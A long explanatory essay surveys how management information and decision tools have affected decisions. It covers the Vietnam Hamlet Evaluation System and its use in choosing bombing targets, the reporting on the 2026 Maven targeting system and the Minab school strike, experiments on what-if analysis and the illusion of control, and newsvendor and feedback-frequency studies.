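Tesco, the British supermarket chain, kept selling a loss-making milk loaf because it attracted highly profitable customers. A report that showed only the profit on each product would have made dropping the loaf look like the right decision.

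Gathering all available data creates extra work, even when storage is cheap. Lyytinen and Grover themselves warn that combining more data produces more chance patterns. If a company tests 1,000 variables unrelated to its sales, about 50 will pass the usual 5% significance test, and someone must spend time ruling them out.

Lyytinen and Grover disagree with Ackoff less than it seems about whether managers need to understand their systems. They argue that a call center manager who cannot follow how software reassigns phone lines can still measure how well it does so. Ackoff found the faulty stock program in much the same way, by comparing its orders with the stock on hand. Lyytinen and Grover also describe companies where departments with conflicting measures shared information successfully, but they don't compare them with companies where sharing went badly. Like Ackoff, they argue from examples,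 which they took from the professional press and their own field work.

Promises like those made for big data appeared decades earlier. Kerssens (2018), in *The Database 'Revolution'*, uses the trade magazine *Datamation* to trace today's data-based view of management to the database software of the 1970s and 1980s. The magazine's writers already treated data as an asset, as raw material and as a direct record of reality. Their articles are evidence of what the industry believed, but they do not show whether managers made better decisions.

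Part of the original plan eventually worked. Haigh notes that in the 1990s companies bought software that joined finance, personnel, sales and logistics in one system, and built large "data warehouses" for reporting. Weak computers were therefore part of the reason for the failures of the 1960s. But the new systems showed only that companies could connect their records, not that doing so led to better decisions, which Ackoff had doubted.

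## The Hamlet Evaluation System in the Vietnam War

In January 1967, American officials in South Vietnam began grading the country's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had asked for a regular measure of "pacification," the effort to win the countryside for the South Vietnamese government and drive out the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Every month more than 200 American district advisers sent in ratings, which officials in Saigon compiled by computer. The Hamlet Evaluation System was narrower than the total systems that companies had planned, but unlike them it went into full operation. It also changed decisions, because military planners used its grades to help choose where to bomb.

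### How a hamlet got its grade

At first, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet himself. His worksheet listed 18 indicators, including Viet Cong attacks, the hamlet's defenses, schools and public works. For each indicator, it described the conditions that merited each grade from A, the best, to E, and he picked the closest description. Averaging the grades, with A counted as 5 and E as 1, gives one score for the hamlet.

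The Hamlet Evaluation System combined security and development into a single score for each hamlet. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* reports that these two underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation that the items had in common. A hamlet with a D on every security indicator and a B on every development indicator would average C, the same as a less dangerous hamlet with a C on every indicator.

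In 1968 two studies found that the advisers' grades did not always match actual conditions. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that the United States then hired a defense consulting firm to design a more objective measure. From July 1969 advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and others quarterly, and a mainframe computer calculated the grade. After a pilot in 1969, planners began receiving the new scores in 1970.

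The program sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group with Bayes' rule. It started by treating all five grades as equally likely, then updated their probabilities after each answer, using a table of how likely that answer was in hamlets of each grade. Suppose, with invented figures, that the Viet Cong attacked 5% of A hamlets in the past quarter, 10% of B hamlets, 30% of C, 50% of D and 70% of E. After a report of an attack, E is the most likely grade, and the expected score, counting A as 5 and E as 1, is 1.97, which rounds to 2, a D. Suppose the next answer is that militia patrol at night, which is true of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of hamlets from A to E. The expected score rises to 2.52, which rounds to 3, a C.

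The program then merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one grade remained. When it merged two, it averaged them and rounded down. Scores of 4.7 and 4.5 both rounded to 5 and produced an A, while 4.7 and 4.49 rounded to 5 and 4 and produced a B.

After the revision, advisers no longer chose the grade, but it still depended on judgment. For at least one group of questions, the probabilities used in the Bayesian processor came from a survey of field officers. Their estimates varied widely. The designers discarded the most extreme estimates and averaged the rest, so the system did not reflect the officers' disagreement.

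### From the adviser to Washington

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company, to test the original version of the system. For the *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of those districts, a separate team of Vietnamese students questioned 543 villagers and 66 local officials in 106 hamlets.

Most advisers rated dozens of hamlets, and a few rated more than 80. They spent an average of about 12 hours a month on the ratings and forms, so an adviser with 60 hamlets had about 12 minutes for each. A third of advisers visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets in a month. The share was higher among those who considered their districts dangerous, at 7 of 11, so advisers saw less of the places where security was most in doubt.

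For much of the rest, advisers relied on South Vietnamese officials, who were describing areas they governed. In 70% of the districts, advisers said these officials were their only source besides their own observation. More than half of the advisers had no training in Vietnamese.

The worksheet was also hard to apply. Advisers had to judge how quickly outside Viet Cong forces could reach a hamlet, but the worksheet didn't specify whether they would come on foot or by motorized boat. Some advisers gave hamlets an E for health care because no mobile medical team visited, even though a good government clinic was five kilometers away. An adviser could record how confident he was in his ratings, but 27 of the 40 thought this entry had little or no value.

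Staff at province headquarters reviewed the ratings, and their objections were mostly about procedure. Clerks then punched the data into computers in Saigon and Washington. In totals for a province or the whole country, errors in opposite directions cancel out, but any optimism the advisers share remains. Pool and colleagues found that advisers had rated 29% of the hamlets more than a full letter grade above the level implied by villagers' answers, and only 2% more than a full grade below it. This did not prove the advisers wrong, since those who used more kinds of sources tended to be more optimistic.

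### Evaluators and critics

The study found the best agreement on security. Advisers' security ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with both the ratings based on interviews with hamlet chiefs and the analysts' own ratings. For development, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.14, respectively. The correlation between advisers' overall ratings and those based on villagers' answers was only 0.07. Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "a reasonably reliable method of estimating security trends" and should continue, but that it was not yet reliable enough for planning hamlet by hamlet.

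Their evidence for the trends was weaker than their evidence for the ratings themselves. They interviewed people in each hamlet only once, so they could check whether advisers and others ranked hamlets alike, but not whether both saw the same changes over time. They argued that consistent optimism would raise every month's figure equally and so would not affect the trend. But 10 of 11 advisers in their first three months agreed with the analysts, compared with 8 of 13 who had served more than seven months, and most of those who disagreed were more optimistic than the analysts. These numbers are too small to prove that advisers became more optimistic during their tours, but if they did, the ratings would show progress even where conditions had not changed. The interviewers also could not enter the least secure hamlets.

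Feichtinger (2022) writes in *Computing Counterinsurgency* that the system was "highly controversial" even at the time. David Donovan, who had watched advisers collect the data, wrote in a 1985 memoir that they were overworked, left the task to subordinates or rushed it, and raised the scores over time to feign progress. Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because scores tended to fall during the years they studied. They also find that large changes in the scores accompanied real changes in security. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which uses the ratings to study killings of civilians, reports patterns that fit existing theories of civil war, which would be unlikely if the ratings were pure noise.

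### Body counts and the pressure to show progress

Pool and colleagues found little evidence that advisers inflated hamlet grades to please the officers who judged their performance. Officers at province headquarters said they did not judge advisers by whether grades rose or fell, and only 1 of the 40 advisers said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two said that the South Vietnamese district chief had pressed them to change a rating, without success. The advisers answered anonymously, but they were reporting on their own honesty. The researchers also warned that if commanders put more emphasis on the system, advisers might take it as a demand for progress.

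The body count shows what could happen when a number mattered more to the people reporting it. McNamara, who had come to the Pentagon from the Ford Motor Company, recruited analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to apply economics and computing to defense. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes two main policies, each with its own reporting system. Hamlet ratings tracked pacification, and estimates of enemy strength tracked attrition, the attempt to wear the enemy down. Attrition would succeed once the Viet Cong lost fighters faster than they could recruit them, so the Army counted enemy dead. The Army also tracked ammunition fired and days of large operations, and the Air Force tracked flights and bomb tonnage. These measures of activity rise with effort, whether or not the effort works.

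Dell and Querubin distrust the body counts because soldiers exaggerated them and counted civilians as insurgents. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the emphasis on body counts encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. Only 19% of the generals who answered a later survey said that commanders had carefully followed those rules before the My Lai massacre became public in 1969. This metric fixation led to civilian deaths. Police departments later had a milder form of the same problem with crime figures. The hamlet grades were closer to the actual goal than the body count was, and advisers' careers apparently depended on them less, which may be why evaluators found less inflation in the grades. In *Bill Warnock's War Story # 6*, a veteran's recollection, Warnock (2019) introduces the grades as an answer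 to the failings of body counts.

### How rounding revealed the effect of bombing

Corps commanders planned most air strikes in South Vietnam in advance, and more than half of the strikes were not responses to fresh intelligence. Planners considered a hamlet's security grade along with enemy movements and the position of friendly troops. Simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets cannot isolate the bombs' effect, because planners may have chosen places where the insurgency was already growing. Dell and Querubin avoided this problem by using the rounding in the scoring program.

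Planners saw only whole grades, because the computer never printed or saved the exact scores. The economists reconstructed those scores using the advisers' answers from old computer tapes and probability tables they found among uncataloged papers at Fort McNair, a military post in Washington. Their calculations reproduced every rounded score. They could then compare hamlets that had barely reached a grade with hamlets that had barely missed it, where conditions were nearly identical but the grades differed.

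The comparison is fair only if the two groups were alike before the grades came out. They had been hit by similar numbers of strikes, and Viet Cong attacks in their areas had been similar since 1964. Advisers could not have deliberately moved a hamlet's score across a cutoff, because the military kept the probabilities secret and the calculation required a mainframe.

The method also requires that the grade affected only bombing. In the quarter after scoring, the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cutoff than for those just above it. The average share was 28%. In 1969, when the computer calculated scores but planners did not receive them, there was no such gap. The grade had no measurable effect on where ground troops, naval forces, militias or development teams went.

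The economists' results imply that hamlets just below a cutoff were about 3.6 points less likely to be secure in the next quarter, as measured by an index that combines the security questions. To estimate the effect of bombing, they divided this gap by the 5.4-point gap in strikes. The result, 0.67, is the estimated effect of strikes in every month compared with none. At the average rate of strikes, the estimate implies that bombing reduced a hamlet's chance of being secure by 19 points.

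The effects lasted until the United States withdrew. The table compares average bombing over that period with no bombing.

| Outcome | Average across hamlets | Change due to bombing, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 |
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 |
| Active Viet Cong political organization | 25% | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack | 16% | +9 |

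Bombing also made local governments 25 percentage points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary school by 16 points. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, and the result for attacks falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the estimates are consistent in direction, and separate military records and opinion surveys show similar patterns.

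A low grade led to more bombing, which made the hamlet less secure and its next grade more likely to be low again. More accurate grades would not have fixed this, because the planners' response to a low grade was itself harmful.

The findings apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of their grade. Planners would have bombed important targets on which they had detailed intelligence regardless of grade, and those strikes may have had different effects. A study of Chechnya found that insurgents attacked less from villages that Russian artillery had shelled, so bombardment does not always backfire. But in a second comparison within Vietnam, Dell and Querubin found that near the boundary between two military regions, hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than hamlets on the Army's side. The Marines put more effort into local security and development projects, while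 the Army relied on heavy firepower. This result is consistent with the bombing findings, though other differences between the two services may explain part of the gap.

The military had the data to check whether bombing worked, because the monthly reports recorded both the strikes near a hamlet and its security afterward. Dell and Querubin got similar estimates when they compared hamlets without using the rounding, so an analyst in 1971 could have seen that security was worse where bombs had fallen. This would not have proved that the bombs were the cause, but it would have been a good reason to investigate. Instead, planners used the grades to pick targets. The historian Gregory Daddis blames the failure on reliance on summary statistics without careful thought about what they implied for policy, not on "a lack of effort" by the people who collected them. In 1967, most headquarters that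 Pool and colleagues visited had used the ratings mainly to prepare briefings. Robert Komer, who had run the pacification program, wrote in 1970 that full use of the system "may have to be left to the academic community."

### Maven and the Minab school strike

In the war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the United States used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed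 flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Newsweek also reports that the military ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would hold the nearly finished review until after the November 3 elections. The Pentagon still had not released it by November 26, so there is no official public account of how much the software, the old images and the people who approved the strike each contributed.

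## Decision support software and what-if analysis in experiments of the 1980s and 1990s

American planners in Vietnam received a grade for each hamlet, but they had no model to project how it would change if they bombed less. Decision support systems, which developers turned to in the 1970s, let managers ask that kind of question. According to Affisco and Chanin's *The Impact of Decision Support Systems on the Effectiveness of Small Group Decisions* (1990), Peter Keen and Michael Scott Morton wrote in 1978 that such software was meant to help with decisions that had enough structure for a computer to be useful but still needed a manager's judgment.

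The most popular feature of decision support software was what-if analysis. The user changes a decision or an assumption in a model of the business, and the computer recalculates the model and shows the projected result (Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, 1996, *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*). Managers could do this with a spreadsheet or with IFPS, a financial planning program.

*How and Why Decision Models Influence Marketing Resource Allocations* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2001) uses a real example from the drug maker Syntex Labs. In 1982 Syntex had the equivalent of about 97 sales representatives working on one drug, Naprosyn, which brought in $214.4 million a year. Its executives estimated that 50% more sales effort would raise those sales by 26%. If a manager enters 145 representatives, the model multiplies sales by 1.26 and by the 70% profit margin, then subtracts $63,000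 per representative. The projected profit rises from about $144 million to about $180 million. The manager can then test other staffing levels, such as 120 or 200 representatives.

What-if analysis saves a manager arithmetic, so he can compare more plans, but unlike the Atlantic cable it brings no new information about the world. It improves a decision only if the model is roughly right and the manager chooses a better plan than he would have without it. Syntex's model met the first condition, since the company's results three years later closely matched the executives' estimates.

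### Business games

By the late 1980s, most claims for decision support systems rested on anecdotes and case studies. Sharda, Barr and McDonnell (1988), in *Decision Support System Effectiveness*, reviewed the relatively few laboratory experiments. Lilien and colleagues counted eleven studies in that review, of which six found better performance with the software, four found no difference and one found worse. Kottemann and Remus (1987), in *Evidence and principles of functional and dysfunctional DSS*, had also reviewed experiments and concluded that the software improved decisions in "disappointingly few cases."

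Some of these studies were unlikely to find a benefit. In one, 43 sales and marketing employees from 19 companies worked on a marketing problem in six groups. They used the software only through trained intermediaries, and it made no significant difference to their performance or confidence. In another, business students who followed a structured procedure planned their careers better, but they did just as well with pencil and paper as with a computer, so the benefit seems to have come from the procedure.

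Sharda and colleagues suspected that weak designs explained part of the disagreement among earlier studies. Many researchers had measured performance only once, had no hard measure of decision quality, or had given people a program they did not understand and could barely query. In their own eight-week experiment, teams of three students from two sections of a business strategy course ran simulated companies in a management game. Teams in one section had a financial model built in IFPS, and teams in the other did not.

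The teams with the model earned significantly more, and their profits varied less. They took longer to make decisions at first, but the difference disappeared after the third week. Their lead in earnings also took time to appear, so a one-day test might have found only that the software slowed decisions. The teams with the model also reported looking at more alternatives and feeling more confident, but neither difference was statistically significant.

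The main weakness is that one whole class had the software and the other did not, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from that of any other difference between the classes, such as ability or teaching.

Affisco and Chanin tried to repeat the result with a different game. In their first attempt, 20 teams played for two simulated years, and half of them had to use a decision support system in the second year. The system made no significant difference. The teams had only 30 minutes of computer time per session, spent much of it on the mechanics of the program, and had no instruction in the models. Wolfe, who had created the software, and Gregg objected that most teams had already settled on a strategy by the second year.

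The second attempt used 16 teams, two modules for production decisions, and proper training. In the first year, the software made no significant difference. In the second year, the teams that had it had significantly lower manufacturing costs. Their earnings relative to the cost of goods were also better, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Sharda and colleagues had found the same delay.

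After the game, two of the eight teams without the software admitted that they had secretly built their own spreadsheets at home. Two teams with the software had handed in its printouts to satisfy the instructor but made their decisions on paper. Affisco and Chanin moved each of these four teams to the other group and reran the analysis. The advantage in manufacturing costs was no longer significant, and only the advantage in earnings remained. Both analyses are flawed, because the original counts spreadsheet users as people without computer support, and the revised one treats teams keen enough to build their own tools as if the instructor had given them the software.

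### Production planning and what users believed

Jeffrey Kottemann, Fred Davis and William Remus studied what-if analysis in simulated production planning. A production planner decides how much a factory will make and how many workers it will employ, usually without knowing exactly what customers will order. Hiring, layoffs, overtime and unsold stock all cost money, and a plan that reduces one of these costs can increase another.

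Davis, Kottemann and Remus (1991), in *What-if analysis and the illusion of control*, compared people's performance with and without what-if analysis. It improved performance for about half the subjects and worsened it for the rest, but all but one believed that it had helped them. Subjects believed this even when they received feedback showing that they had done worse with it. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial similarly overestimated the time that AI saved them.

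The even split is weak evidence that the tool harmed anyone. If the tool had no effect, luck alone would make about half of the subjects do better with it and half do worse. A subject who did worse could also reasonably have blamed bad luck. But with results split evenly, the group had no grounds for believing almost unanimously in the tool.

According to the 1996 paper, two 1994 studies by members of the team had similar results. What-if analysis had no significant effect on the quality of production decisions, but people rated it significantly more effective than working without it and spent significantly longer on the task when they used it. These papers came from the same small group, used a similar task and may share some data, so they are weaker support than independent replications would be.

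The researchers also offered people advice from a simple decision rule, a formula that recommends what to do. People judged what-if analysis to be about as effective as the rule, but in at least one experiment they were badly wrong. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* (Davis and Kottemann, 1995) reports that 157 people who were offered the rule's recommendations underestimated its usefulness and did far worse than it would have done. Describing the rule's benefits had a mixed effect. Feedback that compared each person's performance with what the rule would have achieved worked better, and people who received it thought more highly of the rule, used it more and made better decisions.

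Feedback corrected beliefs in the 1995 study but not in the 1991 study. The two studies involved different tools, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that the 1995 feedback added up the results and compared them with those of a specific alternative, which made it harder to blame luck. Managers almost never get such a comparison at work.

### A model that stops too soon

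The effect of what-if analysis also depends on how far ahead the model projects. Suppose a factory has ten workers, who each make 10 units and earn $4,000 a month. The factory needs 80 units this month and 120 next month. Hiring or laying off one worker costs $3,000, and storing a unit until next month costs $50. The planner can lay off two workers now or keep all ten and store the extra 20 units.

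| | Lay off two workers | Keep all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, month 1 | $32,000 | $40,000 |
| Layoffs or storage, month 1 | $6,000 | $1,000 |
| **Total after one month** | **$38,000** | **$41,000** |
| Wages, month 2 | $48,000 | $40,000 |
| Hiring, month 2 | $12,000 | $0 |
| **Total after two months** | **$98,000** | **$81,000** |

The layoffs save $3,000 in a what-if model that covers one month but cost $17,000 in one that covers two. A planner who trusts the one-month model has made no arithmetic mistake, since both models calculate correctly.

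*The effect of planning horizon on the effectiveness of what-if analysis* (Kottemann and Remus, 1992) compared people given a one-period model, people given a multi-period model, and a control group given no model. In the long run, people with the multi-period model did significantly better than those with the one-period model, as the researchers had predicted. Both groups with a model also did better than the control group in the short run.

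In the long run, however, the control group, which had no model, beat both groups that had one. The factory example can explain why the one-period model did badly, but not why the longer one did too. Perhaps a longer model only delays the problem, because a planner who minimizes costs up to its last month may leave the factory badly placed for the month after. Kottemann and Remus found the result surprising. In the business games, by contrast, the benefits of software appeared late, so the length of an experiment alone does not determine whether software looks useful.

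### The illusion of control

Davis, Kottemann and Remus took their explanation of users' confidence from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who in 1975 described an "illusion of control" in which people expect to succeed more often than the odds justify. In one of her best-known studies, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to part with it than people who had received one. Langer reasoned that taking a more active part usually gives people more control in games of skill, and that they carry this expectation over to games of chance.

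On this account, typing scenario after scenario into a model makes users feel more in control than they are. The 1996 paper also considered a rival explanation, that seeing many projected results, some of them very good, could make success easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. The paper proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations but reported no results. Everyone would read the inputs for ten scenarios, but only some would type them in, and only some would see the projected results.

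Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998), in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, reported a laboratory experiment that bears on the first explanation. People who took an active part in building the model and entering the data had inflated expectations of success, as did people who were familiar with the model and the situation. Those with higher expectations were more satisfied, in a better mood, and less inclined to think further before deciding. They tended to want to refine the model they had rather than build a different one. But these differences in expectations were not associated with how well people performed.

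This supports the claim that using such software can produce misplaced confidence. It does not show that the confidence made decisions worse, although a person who stops thinking early might miss something.

In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, Melone, McGuire and colleagues (1993) had people manage a company's cash and other liquid assets for 24 periods. Everyone could see graphs of how the assets had performed, and half could also use a what-if tool when they wanted to. The researchers measured confidence in four ways at eight points during the task. In general, neither performance nor confidence differed significantly between the groups.

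The exceptions were the best and worst performers. The best quarter of people with the tool were significantly more confident than the best quarter without it, and the same was true of the worst quarters. Extra confidence among the worst performers is clearly misplaced, but a difference that appears only in subgroups is more likely to be due to chance. Rating scales produced more inflated confidence than questions about frequencies, so part of the overconfidence in such studies may come from how researchers ask about it.

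Psychologists have since questioned Langer's finding. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), pointed to four experiments from 1995 that had tried to replicate it, and concluded that the effect was less robust than the 1975 article implied. For *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (2021), Klusowski, Small and Simmons ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In most of them, some people chose a lottery number, a box or a chocolate, while others received one at random.

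In the first nine experiments, people who chose were no more optimistic than people who did not, even though the measures were sensitive enough to detect real control. In a tenth experiment, when the numbers had different odds of winning, people who could pick a number bet an average of 25 cents, and those who could not bet 20 cents. When all the numbers had the same odds, both groups bet 18 cents.

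In four later experiments, people did think that a box was slightly more likely to contain the prize if they had chosen it. With three boxes, they put the chance at 35.6% on average, compared with 32.1% among people who had received a box at random. Klusowski and colleagues traced this to beliefs people already held. In two further experiments, 33% and 26% of participants thought the boxes had unequal chances before anyone had chosen, although the researchers had told them otherwise. People who were allowed to choose could therefore take the box they already favored. Choosing did not raise the estimate for the favored box. In one of the two experiments, that estimate averaged 39.9% among people who had not yet chosen and 38.4% among people who had.

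These results undermine the claim that choice itself creates an illusion of control. They are weaker evidence against the explanation of what-if analysis based on active involvement, because Klusowski and colleagues did not test involvement or familiarity and noted that either might still cause an illusion. A production plan also differs from a lottery because comparing scenarios can improve the plan's outcome.

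Their explanation suggests another source of overconfidence that requires no feeling of control. Suppose a planner tries ten equally good plans, and the model's projection for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $10,000. On average, the plan with the best projection will look about $15,000 better than it is, because the planner has picked the one with the most favorable error. With 25 plans, the gap grows to about $20,000. Similar plans in the same model usually share much of their error, which makes the effect smaller. But a user who takes the best of many projections at face value will still be too optimistic, even if he knows he cannot control demand.

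### Improvements that users did not notice

Decision makers' confidence can also lag behind their results. Lilien and colleagues had 112 first-year MBA students solve two real marketing problems in pairs. In one, Syntex had to decide how many sales representatives to employ and which drugs they should promote. In the other, ABB Electric had to choose 20 of its 88 customers for extra marketing. Every pair had the same data in Excel, but some also had a model for one or both problems, which makes the comparison more realistic than software against pencil and paper.

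The Syntex model recommended an allocation and projected its profit. The ABB model estimated how likely each customer was to buy from each supplier, and the team had to decide how to use the estimates. This difference mattered because both companies had an obvious default. An ABB manager in the case wanted to go after the largest customers, while a consultant had suggested targeting those undecided between ABB and a competitor.

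In both cases the teams with a model made significantly better decisions, measured by the extra sales or profit those decisions would probably have produced. The scoring somewhat favored these teams. Lilien and colleagues scored the Syntex plans with the same kind of profit formula that the software maximized, and the ABB plans with estimates of which customers were undecided. They could defend this because both companies had used the models and recorded what happened, but the result shows only that the software helps when its model is right.

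The teams often did not notice the improvement. Those with a model were significantly more satisfied with their decisions only in the Syntex case. In the ABB case, students without the model reported learning slightly more, though the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. The results may differ because the Syntex software made explicit recommendations and projected profits, which gave users a reason to think they had done well.

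Three senior professors rated the written recommendations, and their scores did not distinguish teams with a model from teams without one either. The strongest predictor of a high score was the length of the team's written explanation, and some teams wrote long reports regardless of how good their decisions were. In the Syntex case, teams with the software wrote shorter explanations. A company that judges decisions by the quality of the memo could therefore conclude that a useful tool had not helped.

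Together with the production-planning studies, this suggests that users' opinions are a poor guide to whether a tool helps. People overrated what-if analysis when it did not help on average, and undervalued a marketing model that did help.

### Information that draws attention

Even accurate information, correctly understood, can lead people to work on the wrong part of a problem. In *Locally Rational Decision Making*, Glazer, Steckel and Winer (1992) reported an experiment with a game that simulated market competition. When information was easy to get, players concentrated on the parts of the decision that it addressed most clearly, and their overall performance could suffer if other parts mattered more for success. Glazer and colleagues called such decisions "locally rational" because each might be the best choice for one part of a plan and still hurt the whole.

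The factory planner could make the same mistake. If the company has an excellent model of its labor costs but little data on defects, the planner might spend a week finding the cheapest staffing plan while customers leave because the products break. Blackwell's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that using information takes no time, whereas the planner could have spent that week on defects.

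This may also explain Kottemann and Remus's results. A model that displays the next few months' costs draws attention to those months, and people without one may think more about what comes later. Kottemann and Remus did not measure attention, so this is a guess.

Glazer and colleagues' finding comes from one game, and whether information helps or harms depends on which part of the decision it describes. If the data had covered the part that mattered most, drawing the players' attention to it could have improved their results. A company would therefore need to know which of its decisions matter most before choosing which data to show its managers. Ackoff had wanted designers to begin by working that out.

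## Frequent sales data and stock-ordering decisions

A daily sales report draws a manager's attention to the latest day. By the mid-2000s, retailers could use radio tags on pallets and cases to track their goods almost minute by minute. Georgia Tech's *Real-time Business Data Can Hurt Decision-making* (2006) quotes marketing researcher Nicholas Lurie, who thought many retailers would choose daily summaries of their tomato soup sales over weekly or monthly ones, expecting a competitive edge. But Lurie and operations researcher Jayashankar Swaminathan had found that more frequent sales data made people worse at ordering stock. Ordering suits this kind of research because, unlike most management decisions, it has a best answer that researchers can calculate.

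### The newsvendor problem

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning, before he knows how many customers will come, and cannot sell the leftovers the next day. He loses what he paid for any unsold copies, and if he runs out, he misses the profit on copies he could have sold. The newsvendor problem is to find the order size that earns the most on average, and it applies to anything that quickly loses its value, such as sandwiches or fashionable clothes.

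If each copy costs 3 and sells for 12, an extra copy earns a profit of 9 when it sells and loses 3 when it doesn't. Ordering more copies raises expected profit until the probability that demand is no higher than the order reaches 9/12, or 75%. In general, the best order is the quantity at which this probability equals (price − cost) / price.

If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, that level is 225. The newsvendor then sells 140.6 copies a day on average and earns 12 × 140.6 − 3 × 225, or about 1,012. He has papers left over on three days out of four, which can make the best order look like a mistake.

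In this example, one day's demand doesn't help predict the next day's. The newsvendor already knows the range of demand, so he should ignore the daily figures and order 225 every day. An order of q earns 1,012.5 − (q − 225)² / 50 on average, so ordering any other amount lowers his average earnings by (q − 225)² / 50.

| What the newsvendor orders | Average daily profit |
|---|---|
| 225 every day | 1,012 |
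| 150 every day, the average demand | 900 |
| The average demand of the last six days | 875 |
| The average demand of the last three days | 850 |
| Yesterday's demand | 750 |

Ordering yesterday's demand costs 262.50 a day. Of this, 112.50 comes from ordering 150 copies on average instead of 225, and the other 150 comes from varying the order with the noise in demand. The newsvendor would do even worse if he knew only how many copies he had sold and ordered that number. His order would fall whenever demand was below it and could never rise.

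People make both errors. They order too close to average demand, which researchers call the pull-to-center effect. *Newsvendor ‘pull-to-center’ effect* (2008) reports that laboratory orders are too low on average when the profit margin is high. In an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000, people ordered 177 on average when the best order was 225. When the cost rose to 9 and the best order fell to 75, they still ordered 134. People also chase demand, moving their orders toward the latest demand figure.

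### Daily and weekly reports

Lurie and Swaminathan's *Is timely information always better?* (2009) reported four experiments on ordering stock. *The Downside of Real-Time Data*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes one in which 76 undergraduates played retailers selling a perishable product in two 30-day games. Some ordered and received a report every day, others every three days and others every six. All of them saw each day's demand, which varied at random within a set range, and their own profits.

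The students who ordered and got reports daily earned less than the others, especially when demand varied widely. Lurie and Swaminathan found that people who got frequent feedback focused too much on recent data, studied it more systematically, and compared too few periods, even though the reports also covered their earlier decisions.

The newsvendor table shows how a single habit could produce this result. Someone who always orders the average demand in the latest report earns 750 with daily reports, 850 with a report every three days and 875 with one every six days. Less frequent reports reduce the harm from this habit because each one averages out some of the noise.

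Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to real stores. The students with daily reports also placed orders daily, so the results cannot separate the effect of seeing figures more often from that of having more chances to react. And because demand was random within a fixed range, new figures were of little use. The experiment could therefore show the harm of frequent data but not its main benefit, early warning of a real change in demand.

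### Sharing sales data along a supply chain

Wholesalers and factories see only the orders from the business one step closer to the shopper, and those orders usually vary more than shoppers' purchases do. Giving every business in the supply chain the shop's till data, called point-of-sale data, looks like an obvious remedy.

Researchers have studied stock ordering with the beer game, in which players run the stages of a supply chain and order from one another. Players tend to give too little weight to the supply line, the stock they have ordered but not yet received. Suppose a shop is 15 units short and deliveries take three weeks. A manager who forgets about outstanding orders will order 15 units every week, for a total of 45 by the time the first 15 arrive. In *Experimental Economics and Supply-Chain Management* (2002), Croson and Donohue survey such experiments and suggest that sharing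 point-of-sale data and shortening delays may reduce this error.

Steckel, Gupta and Banerji tested both ideas in *Supply Chain Decision Making* (2004) and found that shortening the order and delivery cycle helped. Whether sharing point-of-sale data helped depended on the pattern of demand. When shoppers' demand kept changing, as when it rose along an S-shaped curve, the data could distract players from the orders they had to fill and from their own supply line. A wholesaler has to satisfy the retailer, whose orders depend on its back-room stock as well as on what shoppers buy.

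The results resemble those from British India, where railways did more than telegraphs to narrow gaps in grain prices. Faster deliveries help even a manager who pays no extra attention, because they leave less stock in transit for the manager to forget.

### Weekly and monthly feedback in a Spanish repair company

Students playing games may react to data differently from people whose income depends on the result. *The performance effect of feedback frequency and detail* (Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez, 2016) reports a field experiment with 800 plumbers, painters and other home repairers who worked with Multiasistencia, a Spanish company that handles repairs for insurers. The repairers also had to learn from noisy results, though they did not order stock.

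The company asked customers how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10, and called anyone who answered 6 or less a "detractor." Repairers with few enough detractors in a month earned a bonus of 0.70 euros per repair. From May to July 2013, repairers were randomly assigned to receive feedback weekly or monthly, and to see either only their number of detractors or a list of the jobs that had produced them. The managers strongly preferred frequent feedback and allowed only a quarter of the repairers to receive it monthly.

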